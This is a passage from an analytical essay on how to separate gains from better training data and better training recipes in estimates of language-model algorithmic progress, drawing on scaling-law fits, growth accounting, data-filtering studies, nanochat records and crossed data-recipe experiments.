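Even a precise estimate of data efficiency would be ambiguous. If models in 2023 needed fewer tokens than models in 2019 to reach the same loss, the tokens may have been better, or the networks may have learned more from each one. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations, writing, "This is not a question that our model equips us to answer," and leave it to future work.

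An appendix by Ho and colleagues shows how large the effect of the corpus can be. In another team's experiment, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters scored a perplexity of 8.27 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. When the team added Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training mixture, keeping the total amount of text the same, perplexity fell by 32%, to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so the change of corpus had the same effect as almost four years of progress at that rate.

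The comparison overstates the benefit of the new corpus, because the corpus contains the same kind of text as the test. Ho and colleagues expect this effect to distort the results for only a few models in their collection, such as GPT-2, which came out after developers had moved to large web corpora but before they commonly included Wikipedia. Still, if a fitted trend can't distinguish four years of progress from the addition of Wikipedia to the training data, it is weak evidence about what made the models better.

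### Replacing the token count with many benchmarks

In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* took a different route. Single benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model. They then related that number to training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

The slope k is the value of extra compute, and b is everything else that makes a model good for its compute. It is hard to estimate k without mixing in improvements over time, so the researchers used families of models that share a corpus and a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They had enough information for three families: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each.

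The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the yearly multiplier is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate is very sensitive to k, which appears in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 family gives a multiplier of about 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20. The researchers put the overall range at 1 to 50.

Holding the corpus fixed within each family keeps data quality out of k, an improvement on the earlier studies. But the formula has no term for data, so b includes all differences in corpora between families and developers. The study doesn't separate the effects of token count, token quality and architecture.

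The researchers also excluded distilled models, which have inflated multipliers, from the main estimate. This removes one way better data raises b, but only where a developer has disclosed the distillation. The researchers suspect that many recent models were trained on unknown amounts of synthetic data, and they had no threshold for excluding them. They mention that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. When they put the known distilled models back in, the estimate barely moved, to about 5.

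### When the best-equipped developers also have the best data

All these fits assume that developers at any one time have methods of roughly the same quality. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can bias the trend in either direction, because the collected data don't capture all of a model's quality and developers with better methods may choose to use more or less compute than others.

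Suppose the true effect of a tenfold increase in compute is 10 more points on some test. Over one year, average compute grows tenfold and scores rise by 20 points, so better methods and data account for the other 10. That is as much as another tenfold increase in compute would add, so the correct multiplier for methods and data is 10.

Suppose developers with ten times more compute than their rivals also have better corpora, worth 2 points. An investigator who compares models from the same year finds a gap of 12 points and takes this as the value of tenfold compute. That leaves 8 points of the yearly rise for the trend, so the estimated multiplier is 10^(8/12), or 4.6. If the developers with less compute have the better corpora instead, the gap is 8 points, which leaves 12 for the trend and gives a multiplier of 10^(12/8), or 32.

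When developers with more compute also have better data, the investigator gives compute some of the credit for the data. This seems plausible for the largest companies, which can pay for both. The opposite pattern could arise if developers with few chips worked harder on their corpora. Whitfill's summary of the note, posted as *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a simple simulation in which the bias reaches a factor of four in either direction. Experimental results suggest that the figure from Ho and colleagues may be nine times too high, though Whitfill presents this as speculative and the evidence as weak.

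*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids the problem, since models in one family come from one developer. As a result, though, its estimate of k is based on only twelve models.

### The range of yearly estimates

Ho describes Whitfill's argument as potentially devastating, but still thinks that software progress has been fast. The Gradient Updates post compares the available estimates, including two that use other collections of AI models. Scher (2025) picked levels of capability and tracked how quickly the compute needed to reach them fell, while Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a statistical model. The table gives the factor by which the compute needed to reach the same capability falls each year.

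| Estimate | Central value | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher | 16 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, one regression on all models | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models of similar capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 |

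The range for Ho and colleagues is wider than in the original paper because it uses updated data. Estimates that compare a few individual models are especially noisy. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

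Estimates from other sources agree more closely than those in the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues with a guess by Amodei of about fourfold a year and a 2025 estimate of about threefold a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices. The last two imply halving times of six and seven and a half months. But none of the three gives a separate figure for better data, so their agreement on the total doesn't help isolate its contribution.

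The estimates also largely miss post-training. Ho and colleagues set out to measure only pre-training, and the other estimates capture later stages poorly because developers publish little about the compute those stages use. Much of the material people create specifically for AI training, including demonstrations, ratings and practice tasks, goes into post-training. So the estimates probably miss much of what human-supplied data contributed, even within the trend they measure.

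Ho's best guess is that compute efficiency improves about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho says this judgment could change from one day to the next, and it includes better data without separating out its contribution. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released nearly six years after GPT-2 with a recognizably similar architecture, would be about a million times more compute-efficient. Ho doubts that changes in architecture and training algorithms could account for that much improvement and thinks most of it came from better data, but isn't convinced that the numbers add up.

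## How does better data get counted as a better algorithm?

The statistics can't confirm Ho's suspicion about data, because better data and a better algorithm change a fitted curve in the same way. Either one lets a model reach a given loss with fewer tokens, and so with less compute, and researchers count both in the same yearly trend.

### Two histories with the same curve

Let q be the quality of a new corpus relative to an old one, so that one new token is worth q old tokens. Let g be the matching factor for the recipe, so that the new recipe learns as much from one token as the old recipe did from g tokens. (This g is a plain multiple, whereas Ho and colleagues used the letter for a yearly rate.) The Chinchilla law becomes

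L = E + A/N^α + B/(qgD)^β

The two unknowns, q and g, appear only as the product qg, so every pair with the same product predicts the same loss for every model. If q = 2 and g = 3 fit a set of losses, then q = 6 and g = 1 fit them exactly as well. More models or more accurate measurements therefore can't show which pair is correct.

The compute multiplier also depends only on the product qg. A new model with N parameters trained on D tokens reaches the same loss as an old one of the same size trained on qgD tokens. Training takes 6ND operations for the new model and 6N × qgD for the old one, so the multiplier is qg at any budget. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, this product grows by a factor of e^h a year, where h is about 0.90. That estimate is equally consistent with corpora improving at a rate of 0.8 and recipes at 0.1, or the reverse.

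Suppose that in one scenario, developers clean their text until each token is worth four old ones, but keep the old training recipe. In another, they keep the old text and find a recipe that gets four times as much out of each token. The table shows the losses calculated from the corrected Chinchilla constants. The last two columns are for a model that combines the later recipe with the old text.

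| Parameters | Tokens | Old model | New model, either history | Later recipe on old corpus, if the text improved | Later recipe on old corpus, if the recipe improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.39 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.07 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.98 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.95 |

Only the mixed model distinguishes the histories, and developers have little reason to release one, since anybody with a better corpus will use it.

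The example assumes that better text has the same effect as more text. If cleaner data instead lowered E or raised β, the curve would change shape, and an investigator could detect that by fitting a flexible enough formula. To tell whether the corpus or the recipe was responsible, the investigator would also need to know which models had used which corpus.

In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post by Steve Byrnes, one commenter compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter presented this as a large compute multiplier that did not come from distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books (2.1 terabytes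 compared with about 0.1) and on far more news. He also thought that DeepMind might have had a better-tuned recipe, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

### How economists shrank their residual

Growth accounting in economics has the same difficulty, and economists have worked on it for much longer. In 1957 Robert Solow described an economy's output as

Q = A × F(K, L)

where K is capital, L is labor and A is everything that raises output from the same inputs. The growth of A, known as the Solow residual, is the growth of output minus the growth of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. Official US figures that Hulten (2001) reproduces in *Total Factor Productivity* show how this works. From 1948 to 1996, private business output grew 3.4% a year, labor input 1.4% and capital services 3.7%. The figures imply a weight of about 65% for labor, so inputs account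 for 0.65 × 1.4 + 0.35 × 3.7, or 2.2 points. The residual is the other 1.2.

People usually read the residual as technical change, though the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". Hulten explains that it includes the innovation economists want to measure along with measurement errors and omitted variables. A more general version of the formula, Q = F(aK, bL), gives each input its own efficiency factor. If L counts hours of work, b rises when workers are better educated and when firms organize them better, just as the factor on D rises with both q and g.

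Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, aimed to show that the residual would nearly vanish if economists measured outputs and inputs properly. They applied a series of corrections to figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965. Each row of the table includes the corrections in the rows above it.

| Correction | Residual, % a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
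| Combine different goods and inputs according to their value | 1.49 |
| Use better price indexes for buildings and equipment | 1.41 |
| Allow for how heavily firms used their machines and workers | 0.96 |
| Weight each kind of capital by what it would cost to rent | 0.58 |
| Weight workers by the pay that goes with their schooling | 0.10 |

Growth in inputs explained 52% of growth in output before the corrections and 97% after them. The schooling correction removed 0.48 points of the residual, about a third of the total reduction. Most of the rest came from measuring capital differently.

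The result was fragile. When Jorgenson and Griliches started from 1953 instead of 1945, the same corrections left a residual of 0.72% a year, down from 2.12%. They called their adjustment for how heavily firms used machines and workers the weakest part of the study. Edward Denison, another leading growth economist, published a critique arguing that productivity had driven the growth. According to *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (Ramey, 2021), Jorgenson and Griliches revised their study over the next five years and gave productivity a much larger role, though the two sides still disagreed about how to measure capital. So input quality did account for part of the residual, but economists using the same national statistics couldn't agree on how much.

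Correcting for data quality in AI is harder than correcting for schooling in the workforce, because the schooling correction relied on wages. At 1939 rates of pay, an hour worked by a man with at least four years of college counted nearly four times as much as an hour worked by a man with four years of elementary school or less. As the workforce became better educated, the measured labor input per hour rose by 0.6% to 1.2% a year. Tokens have no comparable price. A web crawler collects a page of spam and a page of chemistry for about the same cost, so nobody can weight tokens by price the way Jorgenson and Griliches weighted hours by wages.

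### Qwen3 and Llama 2

Without prices, the case for data rests on comparisons between models. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters should treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms, and that much of what they have recently called algorithmic progress came from data. The main example compares two model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Millidge describes their architectures and training setups as practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the abilities that developers measure.

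Llama 2 trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, which contain some mathematics and code by chance. Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which Millidge thinks developers designed to raise benchmark scores. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to an equally gifted child who has never seen an exam. The prepared child does much better, even if neither has seen the questions. Llama 2 would probably do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008 or the history of internet spam, but hardly anyone tests for those. If Millidge is right, q is large partly because developers choose the tests as well as the training data.

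Millidge also looks for algorithmic changes that could explain the gains and finds few. The largest in recent years was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practices on tasks whose answers a program can check. Even this depends on having the right tasks and a model that pre-training has made good enough to succeed some of the time. Millidge considers most other changes minor by comparison, including adjustments to the attention mechanism and possibly Muon, a newer optimizer. Millidge also cites developers' spending on data labelling.

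Millidge describes the evidence as experience from working in the field and "theoretically just vibes", and the essay gives no figure for data's share. The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't hold compute fixed. Millidge says Qwen3's datasets are bigger as well as better, and training on more tokens takes more compute, so some of the gap between the two families is ordinary scaling. As a fairer test, Millidge suggests training old and new recipes on old and new corpora with the same compute, and expects the corpora to account for most of the gain.

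Byrnes agrees that better data has raised benchmark scores but doubts that it explains the trend Ho and colleagues estimated. They measured perplexity on a fixed text, and Byrnes thinks better training data lowers perplexity only slightly. That seems too strong, because in the experiment from their appendix, changing only the training mixture cut perplexity by 32%. Better data probably matters less for perplexity than for exam questions when the corpus doesn't resemble the test text, but nobody has shown how much less across the models in that study.

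### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

Ho reached a conclusion similar to Millidge's. A tenfold yearly gain implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho reached this conclusion because he doubted that known algorithmic changes could explain so large a gain. Ho's Epoch AI post lists the changes in architecture. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token, and it uses newer forms of attention and a different way of encoding word order.

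Byrnes guesses that changes to architectures, optimizers and similar parts of the recipe have improved training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the corrected split between parameters and tokens. Mixture-of-experts designs account for a factor of two or three. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. His original estimate was three- to fivefold, but he raised it after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the main experimental study hadn't tested, and credited Muon alone with a factor of about two.

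The next table shows how much remains for data and everything else at different yearly rates, assuming recipes contributed a tenfold gain over six years.

| Yearly software progress | Gain over six years | Left after a tenfold gain from recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 64 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | about 730 times | about 73 times |
| 10 times | 1 million times | 100,000 times |

At twofold a year, better data has to account for only a modest gap. At tenfold, it has to account for a factor of 100,000, which is nearly as implausible for data as a factor of a million was for algorithms. In the study with Apple researchers, selecting web documents that resembled benchmark questions gave a multiplier of 4.7, and an early case of distillation gave about 33. Even if the two gains multiplied together, they would come to about 155.

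The estimate of a million may be too high. Nobody has measured the ratio between these two models. The estimate comes from applying Ho's guess about recent progress to a period that began in 2019, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up since post-training became more important. At twofold a year, the low end of Ho's interval, little would be left to explain.

Ho's other explanation is that some algorithmic changes help more at larger scale, so a growing compute budget makes them look like continuing progress. In the experiments behind that idea, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older LSTM network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. But GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the difference between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The better split between parameters and tokens could explain some of it. Ho also points out that models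 improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

A smaller comparison gives data a more believable share. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training small chat models cheaply, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for fuller use of the hardware and 8 for better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. The gains from algorithms and data alone multiply to 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, and data accounts for 56% of that on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes offers the breakdown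 as a plausible story and didn't check it, so the 8 is a guess at what would make the factors multiply to about 600.

### Filtering and exam practice

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) shows how compute figures don't capture improvements to a training corpus. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on different corpora, always for 21 billion tokens, so each run took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. They averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

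Two of the corpora came from FineWeb, whose pages a classifier had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. A model trained on pages rated 0 or 1 averaged 8.83, and one trained on pages rated 4 or 5 averaged 11.82. A model trained on DCLM, another filtered web corpus, averaged 13.77. The compute and the recipe were identical, so the usual decompositions would count the nearly five-point difference between the worst and best corpora as algorithmic progress. The accounts of the final model leave out the compute spent on rating pages and the pages thrown away.

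Gains from data that resembles the benchmarks enter the remainder in the same way, and the study supports part of Millidge's exam analogy. Niklaus and colleagues had a small language model rewrite web pages as tables with a question and answer attached. Compared with training on DCLM, this raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test, by 18.7 points, which adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. The score on HellaSwag fell from 9.25 to 7.66. The researchers warn readers to distinguish generally better data from data whose format matches the benchmarks. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for the SQuAD gain, because the rewritten text overlapped with benchmark questions slightly less than the original web pages did.

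A corpus full of question-and-answer tables that raises the average score also raises the compute multiplier, whether or not the model is more useful. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of estimates of fast progress, because some of the improvement does carry over to other tasks.

### Compute spent on other models

Distillation and synthetic data add another problem, because the developer has moved some of the compute to another model. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, learned from BERT, a Google model from 2018. According to the Epoch AI post, DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters than BERT, kept 97% of its capabilities and used 3% of its training compute. If we count only DistilBERT's own training and ignore the small loss in capability, the multiplier is 1/0.03, or about 33.

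But DistilBERT couldn't exist without BERT. If we count the compute for both, the total is 1.03 times BERT's compute for a slightly worse model, and the multiplier drops just below 1. If ten small models share the same teacher, each is responsible for 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.13 of BERT's compute, and the multiplier is about 8. The multiplier changes with how the teacher's compute is counted, even though the training method is the same. Economists have a similar accounting rule. Hulten notes that the Solow residual is meant to include only costless improvements, so an improvement that someone paid for should be counted as an input.

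The experiments by Niklaus and colleagues show how large this effect can be for synthetic data. The best result came from replacing half of the training tokens with tables written by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average was 17.18, compared with 11.82 for the best-rated FineWeb pages. In the setup that used the least compute, the rewriting for one experiment took 8 GPU-days. Training the 1.2-billion-parameter model takes about 4 GPU-days, by a rough calculation assuming Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. The rewriting, which the usual accounts omit, therefore took about twice as much compute as the training. In the setup that used the most compute, with a 27-billion-parameter generator and a more elaborate prompt, the rewriting took more than 15 GPU-months, over a hundred times as much as the training.

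These proportions would shrink for a larger model, or if many developers used the same synthetic corpus, as they can with the 486 billion tokens the team released. The rewriting also has uncounted human inputs, since SmolLM2 learned to write from human text and the tables contain what people had put on the web pages. Calling the final corpus half synthetic would therefore understate how much of its content came from people.

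Researchers also disagree about whether distillation speeds up progress every year or did so only once. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that inventing distillation gave small models a single jump, after which they improved only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that a student of fixed size learns more from a newer teacher, so the gain recurs with each generation of large models. The commenter accepted this for students of fixed size and agreed that the gain was mostly an improvement in data. A trend fitted to small models can therefore include the growth in their teachers' compute.

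### One web page under different rules

So far, rewriting has counted as an improvement to data, but some people would call it an algorithm. Suppose somebody writes a web page about repairing bicycles. A classifier gives it a high rating, a language model rewrites it as a tutorial, and a new model trains on the tutorial.

Millidge would count the rewritten page as data, because the change is in what the model trains on. Byrnes agrees, and lists filtering, synthetic data, distillation and paid human experts as data-related improvements. The commenter who debated distillation with him argued that better algorithms produce better synthetic data, and so would count the page as an algorithm. The commenter's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from games it played against itself, so it would be odd to call its progress a data improvement. The bicycle repair example is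 less clear, because the instructions came from a person. Another commenter pointed out that a program had selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, which would make filtering algorithmic too.

The choice of rule can change the answer completely. Niklaus and colleagues tested every combination of filtering and rewriting, keeping the model, recipe and number of tokens the same. The table gives the average scores.

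| Corpus | Original pages only | Half rewritten as tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rated pages | 8.83 | 9.63 |
| High-rated pages | 11.82 | 14.30 |

Filtering and rewriting together add 5.47 points. Filtering adds 2.99 points if it comes first and 4.67 if it comes second, an average of 3.83. Rewriting adds 0.80 if it comes first and 2.48 if it comes second, an average of 1.64. These averages are the Shapley values, so filtering accounts for 70% of the gain and rewriting for 30%.

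| Rule | The rewritten bicycle page | Share for data | Share for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the training text is data | Data | 100% | 0% |
| Text that a model wrote is algorithmic | Algorithm | 70% | 30% |
| Model-written text and automatic filtering are both algorithmic | Algorithm | 0% | 100% |

The experiment is the same in every row. If the accounts also included the generator's compute, the comparison would no longer be at equal compute, and part of the 30% for rewriting would count toward compute instead.

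Tasks for reinforcement learning are even harder to classify. Verifiable practice problems written by people and the training method that learns from them are of little use without each other. One commenter concluded that it makes little sense to ask which contributed more. If neither produces any gain alone, the Shapley value gives each half the credit, regardless of how much work went into it.

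None of these rules gives a share to the person who wrote about bicycles. People had written both the low-rated and the high-rated pages before the experiment began, so the 5.47 points required no new human writing. Every score in the table still depended on existing writing.

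## What happens when data and training recipe are swapped separately?

A better corpus and a better recipe can produce identical curves, so telling them apart requires training mixed models, which developers have little reason to release. Training one model with the old recipe on new text and another with the new recipe on old text shows how much each improvement helps by itself. Computer scientists first ran this kind of test on hardware and software, where they met a difficulty that also arises with language models.

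### Old solvers on new computers

A SAT solver is a program that tries to make a logical formula true by choosing a true or false value for each of its many variables. Since the 1990s, solvers have become much better and computers much faster. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the two kinds of progress by running three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor and 1.5 GB of memory. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas.

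They also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. The table gives the average number of formulas solved by the three solvers in each group.

| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 53 | 94 |
| 2019 computer | 80 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

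The new computer lets the old solvers solve 27 more formulas and the new solvers 97 more. The new solvers alone add 41, so 70 of the total gain of 138 formulas appear only when both change. Shapley values, which average over the two orders in which the changes could be made, assign 55% of the gain to the solvers and 45% to the hardware, but about half of the gain comes from combining the two.

The choice of solvers mattered too. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Fichte and colleagues could only use solvers that still ran, and the source code of siege seems to be lost. They also had to avoid the largest modern formulas because the old computer couldn't hold them, so their result covers only problems small enough for both generations of hardware.

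### One recipe, many corpora

The simplest version of the experiment for language models keeps the training recipe fixed and changes only the text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a contest because earlier comparisons of corpora had often used different architectures, settings or amounts of compute. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Entrants filter the pool or add other text, then train a model with a standard recipe and score it on 53 tests. The contest has five sizes, from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens (2.0 × 10^19 FLOP) to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens (1.1 × 10^22 FLOP).

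The team ran 416 experiments of its own. At the largest size, changing only the details of the classifier that chose which pages to keep raised the MMLU score from 35% to 44%. The best classifier was a simple one that looked at pairs of adjacent words and was trained on carefully chosen examples of good and bad pages. Human judgments of quality were of limited use for finding good training text.

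The same web pages can make a better or worse corpus depending on how their text is extracted. Common Crawl supplies extracted text alongside the raw pages, and many earlier corpora used it. Extracting the text again with better software raised the score by at least 2.5 points on CORE, an average of 22 tests on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

To test whether small experiments are a reliable guide, Li and colleagues compared ten ways of building a corpus at several model sizes. Scores at the three smaller sizes had correlations of 0.84, 0.96 and 0.98 with scores at 6.9 billion parameters, and the correlation was highest for the size nearest to it. They also found that gains from better corpora were largely independent of the training settings, an early sign that the effects of data and recipe might add up. However, these correlations concern which corpus is better,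 and a corpus could keep its rank while its lead shrank.

Nvidia made a similar comparison with larger models, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) cites their average scores on ten tests. Training on Nemotron-CC, a corpus that combines filtering with rewriting by a language model, gave 60.1, compared with 57.0 for DCLM, the corpus from the DataComp-LM project, and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu.

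Allen-Zhu then trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens from Nemotron-CC. A standard Llama design with a carefully tuned learning rate scored about 62.6. Adding Canon layers, which give each token direct access to the three tokens before it, raised the score to about 63.6. So changing the corpus added 6.9 points, tuning about 2.5 and the new architecture about 1.

In that order, the corpus accounts for 66% of the 10.4 points between the worst and best models. This share could be misleading because nobody tested the other order at this scale by training a model on FineWeb-Edu with the tuned recipe and Canon layers. The 2.5 points may also include the effect of differences between Nvidia's test software and Allen-Zhu's. As with other synthetic corpora, the training compute figure excludes the compute used to rewrite the text.

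### Changing the corpus in nanochat

Andrej Karpathy's small open project, nanochat, is a more everyday example, in which a developer kept improving a system and at one point replaced its corpus. The project tracks how long eight H100 chips need to train a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE. Its *Leaderboard* gives the settings for the first five records, and RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the project, lists a sixth.

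| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 3.04 | Starting point, trained on FineWeb-Edu |
| February 2 | 2.91 | Lower-precision arithmetic |
| February 5 | 2.76 | Larger batches of text per step |
| March 3 | 2.02 | FineWeb-Edu replaced by ClimbMix |
| March 9 | 1.80 | Recipe changes found by an automated search |
| March 14 | 1.65 | More of the same |

The new corpus brought the largest single improvement, cutting the time by 27%, or a factor of 1.37. Together, the improvements over six weeks cut it by a factor of 1.84, so the corpus accounts for about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. According to nanochat, matching GPT-2 cost about $48 after the corpus change.

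But Karpathy changed more than the corpus. The February record used a 26-layer model, while the March one used 24 layers and trained for more tokens per parameter. The step counts and settings in the *Leaderboard* imply about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP before the switch and 3.0 × 10^19 after it, a drop that matches the fall in training time.

The January run also had 24 layers, so it allows a closer comparison. It needed 12 tokens per parameter on FineWeb-Edu, and the March run needed 9.5 on ClimbMix, a multiplier of about 1.26. Karpathy changed the arithmetic and the batch size between the two runs, so neither 1.26 nor 1.37 measures the effect of the corpus alone, though the true figure is probably near them.

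Random variation is also large at this scale. Karpathy ran the March settings seven times, and the scores ranged from 25.1 to 26.8, with a mean of 25.71. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2's 25.65. Validation loss is less noisy, but it can't be compared across the two corpora because the held-out text changed too.

Karpathy had earlier tried replacing FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb, DCLM and the Olmo corpus, and each gave worse results. This conflicts with the Nvidia runs and with Niklaus and colleagues, who found that DCLM did much better than the best-rated FineWeb pages with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The results may conflict because nanochat's settings had come to suit FineWeb-Edu, which put any other corpus at a disadvantage. If so, even a careful swap partly measures how well the new text fits the old recipe.

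ClimbMix is the product of a search. In Nvidia's *CLIMB*, researchers sorted text from Nemotron-CC and another public corpus into 20 groups by topic, then used small models to predict which mixture would train the best model. The search gave 28% of the weight to a group covering technology, mathematics and legal text that makes up less than 7% of the pool, and about 1% to a group covering books, education and history that makes up more than 9%. The researchers scored trial mixtures on practice questions from PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, three benchmarks that are part of CORE. If they used the same questions to build ClimbMix, some of nanochat's gain comes from data chosen partly for its results on the test.

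### One corpus, many recipes

Speedruns instead keep the data fixed and let the training recipe change. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants all use the same corpus to train a small GPT-2, starting from a design with 124 million parameters, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb. The fastest run on eight H100 chips wins. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The time fell 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

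None of that came from better text, though much of it came from using the chips more fully, which doesn't reduce the FLOP. METR credits a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contributors took directly from papers and software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. One record got a 30% speedup from adopting a newly released attention routine. Some of the inventions spread further, including Muon, an optimizer that appeared in the third record and was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

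Growth in results per FLOP is the number to compare with other estimates. METR cites two independent analyses that both put this growth at about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Whitfill, who made one of the two estimates, gets a total speedup of 707 times on the same hardware when also counting faster arithmetic and better attention software.

These contests also show how much the result depends on effort. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contributors had added more than a dozen techniques before the record settled near three minutes from January to July 2025. It then fell by another 20%. A newer track fixes the model and architecture as well as the data. Prime Intellect released about 10,000 logs of AI agents competing on it, and found that the agents were good at searching optimizers and settings but needed new human records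 to keep improving.

A test with one corpus can miss an improvement that appears on another. Allen-Zhu first tried Canon layers with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu or SlimPajama, and the gain was generally smaller than the difference between random seeds. With a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, every matched comparison favored Canon, and the 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers reached the same MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. Allen-Zhu can't say whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference, because both changed.

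### Every recipe on every corpus

A crossed experiment gets around this by training models with every combination of several recipes and several corpora. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han published one on the website of Patel's interview program, the Dwarkesh Podcast. It is close to the test Millidge had suggested. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe and one public corpus to represent what was openly known at the time.

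The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Between the two, developers changed the optimizer, the way a model encodes word order, the normalization inside each layer and the starting values of the weights, among other things. The corpora run from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which was built by filtering far larger web scrapes with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

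Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied the split between parameters and training tokens, and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. That loss is a valid measure here because it only compares models trained on the same corpus. They compared the finished models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. All runs used the same tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

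The compute multipliers come from curves of score against compute, one for each combination of data and training recipe. Each point on the curves used at least three random seeds. A separate grid of all 49 combinations, at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, used one seed per combination.

At the largest budget, the new corpus gave a multiplier of 12.0, or 1.51 times a year, and the new recipe gave 3.7, or 1.24 times a year. The recipe figure is close to Byrnes's original guess of three- to fivefold for changes since 2018, which he later raised.

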